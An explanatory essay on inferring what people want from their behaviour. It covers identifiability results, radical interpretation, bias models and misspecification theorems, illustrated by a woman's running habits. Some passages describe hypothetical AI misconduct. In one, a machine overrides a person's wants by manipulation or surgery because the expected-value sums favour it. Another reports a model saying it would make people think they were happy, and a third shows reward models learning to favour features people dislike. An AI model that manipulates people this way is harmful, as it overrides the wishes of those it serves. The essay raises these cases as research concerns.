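Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs treat a person as a policy, meaning a rule connecting situations to actions. But a brain contains more than a policy, and two people with the same policy might differ inside. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he does. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions for this hand.

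If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see what she wants. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which would mean she wants money. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which would mean she is trying to lose because she is pursuing Bob.

This is an advantage over watching Alice play, but it depends on knowing what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and neurons aren't labeled. To decide that a pattern of activity in Mara's brain is a desire to run, rather than a habit or a worry, a neuroscientist would need to know what it is connected to and what counts as a desire.

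Alice could also tell us what she wants, but what she says is part of her policy, so for any reward function, some planner would lead her to say the same thing. Treating her statement as a sincere report rules out the planners that match it to a different reward function, but only by assumption.

### Why watching longer doesn't help

Scientists who can't decide between two theories normally collect more data. By Bayes' theorem, each new observation multiplies the odds between the theories by

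P(observation | first theory) / P(observation | second theory).

For the versions of Mara with λ = 1 and λ = −1, this ratio is 0.2/0.2 on each morning when she runs and 0.8/0.8 on each morning when she doesn't. Both equal 1, so the odds are unchanged after 20,000 mornings.

Physicists can also have rival theories that make identical predictions, but they can ignore the choice because it has no practical effect. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. When two accounts of Mara predict the same behaviour, however, the choice between them determines whether an assistant wakes her or lets her sleep.

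A reader of that essay gave a more worrying pair of examples. Some people who drink coffee every day would prefer not to need it, and we would like a machine to infer this and treat their coffee drinking as a mistake. But such a machine could also treat not taking heroin as a mistake, because people who try heroin tend to behave as if they want more.

Simplicity and accurate prediction may still be enough for someone who only wants to predict behavior. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* connects the result about Occam's razor to the distinction between predicting what people will do and satisfying their preferences. Dennett's intentional stance aims at prediction, so an observer who takes it can switch freely between models that predict equally well. An assistant that aims to satisfy people's preferences can't do this, because it has to identify those preferences correctly.

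### When the machine can change the person

The ambiguity becomes more dangerous if the machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can either leave a person alone or override them, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Once overridden, the person acts exactly as if they wanted something new that the machine chose.

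The person's full policy covers both cases, and three accounts fit it. The person may be rational throughout and want the new thing once overridden. They may have lost control of their behaviour but happen to be doing what they now want. Or they may still want what they always wanted and be acting against it. Most people would choose the last account, which is the only one in which the machine has done anything wrong.

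Even a machine that is nearly sure of the last account may have a reason to override people. Suppose that it gives that account a probability of 99 per cent. Left alone, the person would get 10 by their original wants. If the machine instead gives them a craving that is very easy to satisfy, they would still get 9 by their original wants, and 200 if the craving counts. The expected value of overriding them is

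0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91,

which is more than 10. The machine gets to choose the craving, so it can look for one that makes the small probability pay. If the person is not fully rational to begin with, it has a further reason to interfere, because it could make them better at pursuing what they already want.

### What the person believes

A planner also contains the person's beliefs, which can obscure what they want, as with the student who chose a law degree. Suppose that Mara thinks there may be ice on the path. A good run is worth 2 to her compared with staying in bed, and a fall is worth −10. If q is the probability she gives to falling, then

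Δ = 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q.

With λ = 1, Mara's 20 mornings give Δ = −1.39, so q is about 28 per cent. On this account, she likes running but is afraid of the ice. If she never thinks about ice, the same mornings imply that she doesn't like running.

Knowing exactly what someone wants would not reveal everything they believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the AI's goal and knows that it always picks the treatment it believes is best. Treatment A is known to succeed for exactly three in five ordinary patients, and treatment B for exactly two in five. Blood pressure also affects the results, and the AI now has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

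Bellot and colleagues described two models of how the treatments work, either of which the AI might have learned. The models make the same predictions for ordinary patients. For patients on the second drug, one model gives treatment A a success rate of 80% and treatment B 20%, while the other gives A 40% and B 80%. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it learned, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will prescribe to these patients. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues derived an exact test for when this happens. Past behaviour is more likely to rule out choices when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

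In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that a theorist knows a system's whole policy, and ask which goals and beliefs would make that policy optimal. A goal is an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. The beliefs describe the surroundings the system takes itself to be in, which may be nothing like its real ones. This framework lets both the goal and the believed surroundings vary, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the surroundings as known and varies only the goal.

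McGregor and colleagues found that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if a system believes it will fail whatever it does, all policies are equally good, so that belief fits any behaviour. There are usually many interpretations, and they can be very different. They therefore doubt that one can separate agents from everything else by behaviour alone, as Orseau and colleagues had tried to do.

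Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also explain the same behaviour in less trivial cases. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that her letter has arrived may still phone with the same message in case the letter was lost. To infer her beliefs correctly, an observer has to know that one delivery is enough for her. An observer who thinks she wants to deliver the message as many times as possible may misjudge how much she trusts the post.

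*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a system's behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal, given some beliefs, exactly when the system is deterministic. A deterministic system always does the same thing after the same history. If a policy chooses at random between running and staying in bed, its chance of success is an average of the chances for the policies it mixes. At least one of those policies must do at least as well as the mixture, so the mixture can't be the single best policy.

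A deterministic system can always be interpreted as believing that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. This isn't necessarily the only interpretation, because many different combinations of goals and beliefs may single out the same behaviour. The result can fail when the system has limited abilities. For example, a driver who can't remember which junctions she has passed may do better by turning off at random than by following any fixed rule.

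McGregor and colleagues don't offer a way to rank the interpretations. They suspect it will rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They also suspect that limits on memory and computation may help explain why some interpretations are better than others.

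## Assumptions that narrow the answer, and the cost of getting them wrong

People work out what others want every day, and mostly get it right. When Mara runs for a bus and misses it, her neighbour concludes that she wanted to catch it, without considering that she might have wanted to miss it and timed her run to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that he can't have learned what she wanted from her movements alone, so he must be assuming something about her. Philosophers tried to write such assumptions down long before engineers needed them.

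### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter could work out what her sentences mean from when she accepts them if he knew her beliefs, or learn her beliefs by listening if he knew what her sentences mean. Because he knows neither, Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he has to work out both at once. Davidson compared this to decision theory, which derives beliefs and desires together from choices.

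The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, which is called the principle of charity. Lepore (1998) points out in *Conceptual schemes* that any interpreter who succeeds by this method will therefore find that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like his own.

This does little harm for beliefs, because the interpreter and the speaker can observe the same things, such as whether it is raining. It is riskier for desires, since an interpreter who loves running will tend to see Mara's lie-ins as lapses, while one who loves sleep may think the mistake was setting the alarm. An assistant has to act on one interpretation or the other, and no rule converts "Mara wants to run" into "Mara wants to sleep". This makes her case different from the one Davidson described. He accepted that several interpretations can be equally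 good, but he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which are interchangeable because a fixed rule converts one into the other.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charge of each particle, and no other facts about him in particular. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis was not proposing a practical method. He wanted to know how the physical facts about a person could determine the mental ones, and he suggested six principles:

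1. Charity. Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, after allowing for the life he has led.
2. Rationalisation. His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. Ideally, each action is the one with the highest expected utility.
3. Truthfulness. He tries not to utter the sentence for "a lion is present" unless a lion is present, and expects the same of others.
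4. Generativity. A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
5. Manifestation. He is normally disposed to say what he believes.
6. The triangle. His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

The charity principle requires that one way of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, could have produced both our outlook from our lives and Karl's outlook from his. Karl does not have to agree with us. Lewis added "approximately" because upbringing can change basic values too, for example by teaching someone to like raw eel.

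Together, the first two principles rule out all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd accounts of Mara. Rationalisation rules out the account on which everything she does is a mistake. It allows the account on which she wants exactly whatever she does and, strictly speaking, the account on which she wants nothing, because if every option is worth 0, whatever she does is tied for best. Only Charity rules out these two, since nobody who shared our basic values would end up with such wants by living Mara's life. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from assuming that she shares our basic values.

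Lewis allowed that some questions stay open because sometimes no account satisfies every principle, and different compromises give different answers. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and Mara, who sets an alarm and then ignores it, may be another. But he refused to believe that two different accounts of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that some principles were still missing. He called this a credo and gave no argument that the missing principles exist. He also admitted that he couldn't see how to state a version of Manifestation for desires, although he thought there should be one. An assistant would need that principle to learn what Mara wants by asking her.

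In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue that the gap is already serious at the second principle. Davidson and Lewis both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person's preferences determine only the product of how probable something is and how desirable it is. Suppose that Karla would quite like snow at Christmas and would love a promotion, and that news which changes nothing has a desirability of 0. Two interpreters might describe her as follows:

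| | Snow: probability × desirability | Promotion: probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|
| First interpreter | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 |
| Second interpreter | 0.60 × 0.167 = 0.10 | 0.72 × 0.375 = 0.27 |

If the second interpreter adjusts everything else by the same rule, both descriptions fit all of Karla's preferences. But in the first, she thinks snow is more likely than the promotion and wants the promotion three times as much, while in the second, she thinks the promotion is more likely and wants it 2.25 times as much.

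Other decision theories remove this freedom but have their own problems. Savage's theory requires people to rank impossible acts. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which of two things a person thinks more likely, which an interpreter who knows only physical facts doesn't have. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that no existing theory lets an interpreter derive a single correct account of an ordinary person from the physical facts.

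### Noise and named biases

Engineers avoid part of this difficulty by specifying the person's beliefs themselves. They usually assume that the person knows how the world works, then apply noisy rationality, which is roughly Lewis's second principle with room for slips. Assuming noisy rationality fixes the sign of λ and lets an observer infer how strongly someone wants a thing, but the observer has to treat every slip as random. The assumption is also stronger than it looks because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know exactly how good each option is before choosing unreliably among them.

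Many mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We conclude that the student wanted to finish on time because we know people often underestimate how long a task will take. Noisy rationality assumes no such tendency, so it leaves open the possibility that the student overestimated the work and had hoped to finish even later.

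An observer could add the bias to its model, but it has to add the right one. If it wrongly assumes that the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared how well an observer inferred their rewards when it knew the bias and when it assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong model made the inference much worse than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them, and some known biases even improved it. In one example, a short-sighted walker sees at most four steps ahead, so he heads for a poor reward nearby and never notices a much better one further off. The observer who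 assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

A recent method keeps the noisy formula but varies λ. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Normally one value of λ covers all the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing it to offset bias, so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less. At λ = 0 the formula gives both answers the same probability of being chosen, so the comparison has no effect on the reward model. The observer doesn't have to model each bias in detail, but still needs a way to identify the judgements that don't reflect what people want.

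### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the planner. They knew this was impossible without further assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Lewis had done something similar in a postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, where he judged a scheme of interpretation by how well it fits many individuals and times together. But consistency across tasks doesn't rule out a planner that seeks the opposite of what the person wants, so Shah and colleagues added one of two assumptions: that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

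They tested this on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares held a reward or penalty. One simulated person planned perfectly, and five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. Another six were the same but with random errors added. The network inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples. A perfect planner then pursued the inferred rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the available true reward it collected. On average it collected 67 per cent if the observer had assumed perfect planning and 80 per cent if it had assumed noisy rationality. Learning the planner raised this to 90 per cent when some rewards were known, and to 86 per cent when the network instead started by imitating a perfect planner.

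Without either assumption, the figure was about 3 per cent. The results for the simulated person who planned perfectly are especially striking:

| Observer's planner | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact model of the planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

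High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. Of the three observers, the one that predicted best had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, so someone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst at inferring values.

The last row also shows why Shah and colleagues were disappointed. Replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. But exact models are fragile. When the same simulated person made random errors, the exact model of a perfect planner led to only 8.7 per cent of the available reward.

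### Statements and corrections

An observer can also learn from what people say. If Mara moves the alarm from 6:00 to 7:00, an assistant can treat the correction as a choice and ask which wants would have made it likely. It then has to know what else she could have chosen. If the clock allows any time, the correction suggests that she prefers 7:00 to 8:00, but if it offers only 6:00 and 7:00, the assistant can't learn anything about 8:00 from her choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors about the available options in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and found that some were catastrophic for the inference.

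Words help because a choice alone has too many possible explanations. Two flats may differ in rent, light, noise and hundreds of other ways, and choosing one doesn't show which difference mattered. In the experiments in *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models that had to explain a choice in words reliably gave reasonable explanations that suited the subject. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. The models have learned from what many people have written about their choices, and they explain the next person's choice as if that person were similar.

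*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a more structured method. A language model lists an agent's possible preferences, estimates which actions each would make likely, and revises its estimate of the agent's preferences as the agent moves. The researchers tested the method on agents walking towards restaurants, some of which were closed. In the first study, the method's conclusions were sensible. In the second, the researchers gave all the systems the same list of possible preferences and compared their results with an exact calculation by Bayes' theorem. But that calculation also makes assumptions about how agents choose, so a system that matches it perfectly reproduces those assumptions, even if real people don't choose that way.

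Comparisons with human judgements are a harder test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined models trained to predict which answers people prefer, using pairs of answers that isolated superficial features such as wordiness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models had learned to favour features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

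Dragan (2024) said in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. Language models now have that kind of information. Her newer worry was that developers train systems on a reward inferred from feedback, which may be wrong, rather than training them to pursue what people want according to the models' information. Asking a model directly was not yet reliable either. Dragan asked one whether it would make people think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered yes when she asked for only a yes or no, but no when she also asked for an explanation.

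*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language models, rather than people, from the moves they make in games. The value an observer assigns to a move depends on what they assume about how the model plans and how its partner will respond, even if the model's preferences stay the same. An observer with the wrong assumptions could mistake poor planning for an unusual preference.

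### Inferring one value from another

Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, though he has never met the man. He can infer this because a scorpion would threaten other things that the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx argues that values generally support each other in this way, so an observer who knows some of them can work out others. He writes the value of an outcome o as

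V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, in the person's own opinion, to the expected value of a further outcome x.

His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 8. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is

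(−10 × 0.08) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.2.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding. An observer who uses the formula can infer that she wants to avoid flu and would probably welcome other protection against it. De Font-Reaulx thinks this kind of inference would also help with disasters that have never happened, since most would destroy things people are already known to value.

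This is a good account of how we guess at strangers' wants, but it works best for wants that nearly everyone shares. Few people need evidence about the cousin and the scorpion, but many would need it about raw eel. With this formula, the observer also has more to find out. Mara's 20 mornings without the lock imply that she values running at −1.39 compared with staying in bed. She might value running itself at −3.00 and its effect on her health at 1.61, or she might value running itself at −1.39 and not think about her health at all. In the first case, she might be glad of a pill with the same benefits. The mornings don't show which is right, though her other choices about her health might.

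People can also have false beliefs about cause and effect. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether a machine should help someone smoke if they do so only because they think it is harmless.

### When small errors do great damage

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly the damage grows with the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

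Suppose people can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer assumes they usually set it near the point they like best. Someone sets it to exactly 0.2, so the observer concludes that she likes it at about 0.2. But she might like it at 0.9 and also be strongly drawn to exactly 0.2, though not to the points on either side. This quirk affects so little of the dial that her overall behaviour is almost what the model predicts for someone who likes 0.9, yet it makes 0.2 her single most likely setting. Hong and colleagues proved that this can happen in any task with continuous actions, whatever model the observer assumes and whatever the data. However small a difference from the model is allowed, there is a possible person who stays within it and would be likely to produce the data, but whose reward is so different from the inferred one that the squared error is over half the largest possible.

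They consider such a person unrealistic, because her quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Their encouraging result excludes her. It requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ for the observer's estimate of them, then

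average of ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's in the situations the person meets, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to reward. With c = 0.1 and D = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.2. Halving D halves this limit, so improving the model is worthwhile.

The limit can be too loose to help, however. One common error concerns the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Hong and colleagues proved that, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, D is at most

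4 × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)),

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ the observer's guess. If these are 0.99 and 0.98, the formula guarantees only that D is at most 200. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

Experiments were more reassuring. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the human players, the better the observer inferred where they were trying to land. But the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The theory also assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true of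 what people want in general.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allowed any reward function, not just those described by a few adjustable numbers. They asked in what ways the observer could be wrong about the person and still infer a reward that recommends the right behaviour.

If the observer assumes that the person always chooses optimally, no error is safe. If the observer assumes noisy rationality and needs only the best policy, the person can depart from the noisy formula in any way, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer needs to rank all policies correctly, the only safe error under noisy rationality is a wrong value of λ, which must still be positive. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people also value variety in their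 own actions. For the full ranking, the only safe error under this model is a wrong weight on that variety.

Mara's case shows why the condition about the best action matters. Without the lock, she stayed in bed on 16 of 20 mornings. If she really wants to run, she took the best action less often than the worse one, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the noisy formula gets the sign of her preference wrong.

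A wrong λ doesn't change the order of Mara's options because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The scale would matter, though, to an assistant that had to weigh her wants against her partner's.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the errors. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they are exact opposites. They proved that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, a tiny change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1. If λ = 1 and Δ = 0.02, Mara runs on 50.5 per cent of mornings, and if Δ = −0.02, she runs on 49.5 per cent. The two rewards rank running and not running in opposite orders, but telling them apart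 would take thousands of mornings. The mistake could matter even though she seems to care little, because the mornings reveal only λΔ, and a slight tendency could also come from a strong want that she pursues very unreliably.

Their results about the discount factor are more surprising. Suppose someone pays 99 today and receives 100 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exchange is worth nothing to her, even if both sums are a thousand times larger. An observer who assumes 0.98 calculates a loss of 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and has to invent some other benefit of the same size to explain why she doesn't mind. Because her behaviour sets no limit on the sums, the observer's mistake can be arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

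The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about how the world works. An even-money bet on a fair coin has an expected value of zero at any stake, but an observer who thinks she has a 51% chance of winning values a 1,000 stake at 20. Skalse and Abate proved that, under either kind of error, almost no model in use can guarantee a distance of less than 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. At a distance of 0.5, the two can be almost unrelated.

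These theorems seem to conflict with Hong and colleagues' optimism, mainly because the two studies allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work directly, pointing out that two rewards can be numerically close and still favour opposite actions, so a small numerical error may not be a small mistake. But the most damaging examples need rewards with huge sums that cancel exactly, which Hong and colleagues' experiments excluded. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding such rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is not one of them.

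Recent positive results also restrict the rewards they consider. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes a fixed set of parameters and proves that the bias from an inexact model of the world shrinks roughly with the square root of that model's error, so cutting the error to a quarter about halves the bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for people whose behaviour fits some reward close to their true one. Both results are useful to an engineer who knows roughly what people might want, but someone has to decide that in advance, much as Lewis's interpreter starts from values like our own.

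### Facts about people and judgements about them

Lewis thought that his principles partly define belief and desire, so that nothing counts as a desire unless it more or less fits them. He thought they also support the empirical claim that nearly every human being has states that fit. Davidson put more weight on norms. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without considering standards of coherence and rationality.

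The engineers' assumptions are mixed too. The claim that people misjudge gravity in Lunar Lander is empirical, and the experiment supports it. But the researchers could recognise the crashes as mistakes only because they assumed the players wanted to land on the pad. They could test this by paying players for each safe landing and seeing whether they improved, but then they would be assuming that the players wanted the money. Every test of how well people choose assumes something about what they want. Such assumptions are usually reasonable, and Shah and colleagues relied on them when they trained their network to learn a planner from tasks with known rewards.

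Other assumptions are normative, and more experiments wouldn't settle them. Shah and colleagues list risk aversion among people's systematic biases, along with short-sightedness. An observer can measure how much money Mara gives up to avoid a gamble, and can predict very accurately what she will do with her savings, without knowing whether her caution is an error. An assistant that treats it as an error will move the savings into shares, while one that treats it as something she wants will leave them in the bank.

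## Choices that conflict from one occasion to the next

On all 30 evenings, Mara set her alarm so she could run the next morning, but she stayed in bed on 16 of the 20 mornings without the lock. An observer could infer that her values change overnight and change back during the day, or that her values are fixed but the weight she gives to a cost or benefit depends on how soon it will arrive.

### Discounting

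Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, a reward t days away has a weight of γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Each extra day of waiting shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so two future rewards keep their relative weights as they approach. Someone who discounts this way will still want to follow today's plan later if they learn nothing new. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits the economist Robert Strotz with proving in 1955 that no other form of discounting guarantees this.

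Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply they discount. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her today, so she takes the $100. From a month away, the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23, so she prefers to wait the extra day, but when day 30 comes she takes the $100 after all.

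Strotz's problem was what such a person will do, given that the plan they like best today is one they won't want to follow later. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising the next day costs 16, and the benefit on the day after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

on the first day. A day later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person joins the gym, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. An observer who sees someone walk past the gym therefore can't tell whether they don't care about exercise or know themselves too well to pay for it.

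Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which represents present bias by multiplying everything after today by an extra factor β below 1. The weights are 1 today, βγ tomorrow, βγ² the day after, and so on.

### Mara at night and in the morning

Suppose that a run costs Mara 4 in effort while she is out and brings her 5.2 in health and good spirits later. Let β = 0.5, with no other discounting. In the evening both the cost and the benefit lie ahead, so the run is worth

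0.5 × (5.2 − 4) = +0.6.

In the morning the cost is immediate, and she discounts only the benefit:

−4 + 0.5 × 5.2 = −1.4.

She sets the alarm because of the first figure and stays in bed because of the second. With λ = 1, a value of −1.4 gives her a 20 per cent chance of running, which matches her 4 runs in 20 mornings. The earlier estimate of −1.39 therefore describes her morning choices well. But if present bias is a flaw in how she pursues what she wants, rather than part of what she wants, the run is worth 5.2 − 4 = +1.2 to her, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

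Someone without any present bias could leave the same record. Her tastes might differ between evening and morning, so that she values a run at +0.6 at ten at night and at −1.4 at six, when she is sleepy. There is then no bias to correct for, and +1.2 doesn't describe anything about her. An experimenter could try to tell the two accounts apart by offering Mara a treat worth 2 for running. If she has present bias, a treat on the spot raises the morning value of the run to +0.6, while the same treat a week later raises it only to −0.4. But a defender of the changing-tastes account could reply that Mara also has a taste for immediate treats when she is sleepy.

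Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, offer another explanation, in which people are perfectly patient but can't picture the future clearly. They estimate how good a future event will be by imagining it, and because imagination is unreliable, they move the estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand. If that prior expectation is 0, and the errors of imagination vary as much as the true values do, the estimate is on average half the true value. Mara's 5.2 then becomes 2.6, just as it does with β = 0.5. An assistant that accepted this account might help her by giving her better information about the benefits of running. But if she has present bias instead, she already knows the benefits, and more information would make no difference.

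Her use of the lock is evidence about whether she foresees her lie-ins. Suppose she has present bias, and that staying in bed with the lock on costs her 3.6 because of the ringing, which is about the size of the lock's effect in the earlier calculation. From the evening, a run is worth 0.6 and a morning of ringing costs 1.8. A sophisticated Mara expects to run nine times in ten with the lock and one time in five without it. The next morning is therefore worth

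0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36

with the lock and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 without it, so the lock is worth 0.24 to her. A naive Mara thinks that she will see things in the morning as she sees them now. She expects to run on about 65 per cent of mornings without any help, and the same calculation makes the lock worth only 0.01.

Mara's use of the lock suggests that she is sophisticated but doesn't prove it, because the noisy formula allows for people doing things that aren't worth doing. She used the lock on 10 of 30 evenings. The formula predicts this for a sophisticated Mara if the nuisance of switching the lock on is set at 0.93, and for a naive Mara if it is set at 0.71. Her use of the lock doesn't show that she has present bias either, because she would have the same reason to use it if her tastes differed between evening and morning and she knew it.

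### Inferring preferences from people who give in

Evans and colleagues were concerned about people like the smoker who smokes every day and wishes to quit, so they wrote a program whose possible explanations for observed behavior include present bias and false beliefs.

The examples use a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the second donut shop, and she goes in and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. If she had wanted the cafe all along, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she set out for the cafe and didn't foresee that she would be tempted. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donuts.

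The program assigns each restaurant an immediate reward and a delayed one, so donuts can be most tempting from close by. It starts with a wide range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisily they choose. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate which of them would probably have taken the observed route. From Alice's route, the program inferred that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, but not enough to have resisted them.

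Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two outings that suggested the walker liked the cafe, followed by either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated several explanations for the route, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

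The second experiment left out the earlier outings and the assurance about the walker's knowledge. The researchers asked 31 people to explain Alice's route in their own words and 40 people to explain Beth's. Temptation was a less common explanation than false belief or simple preference. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or she might have liked the other branch better. The program also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation can account for the routes only if the values of the cafe and the donuts are finely balanced.

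In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts on two outings and the cafe on one, when the walker took Beth's detour. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the cafe at 59 per cent. A version without present bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

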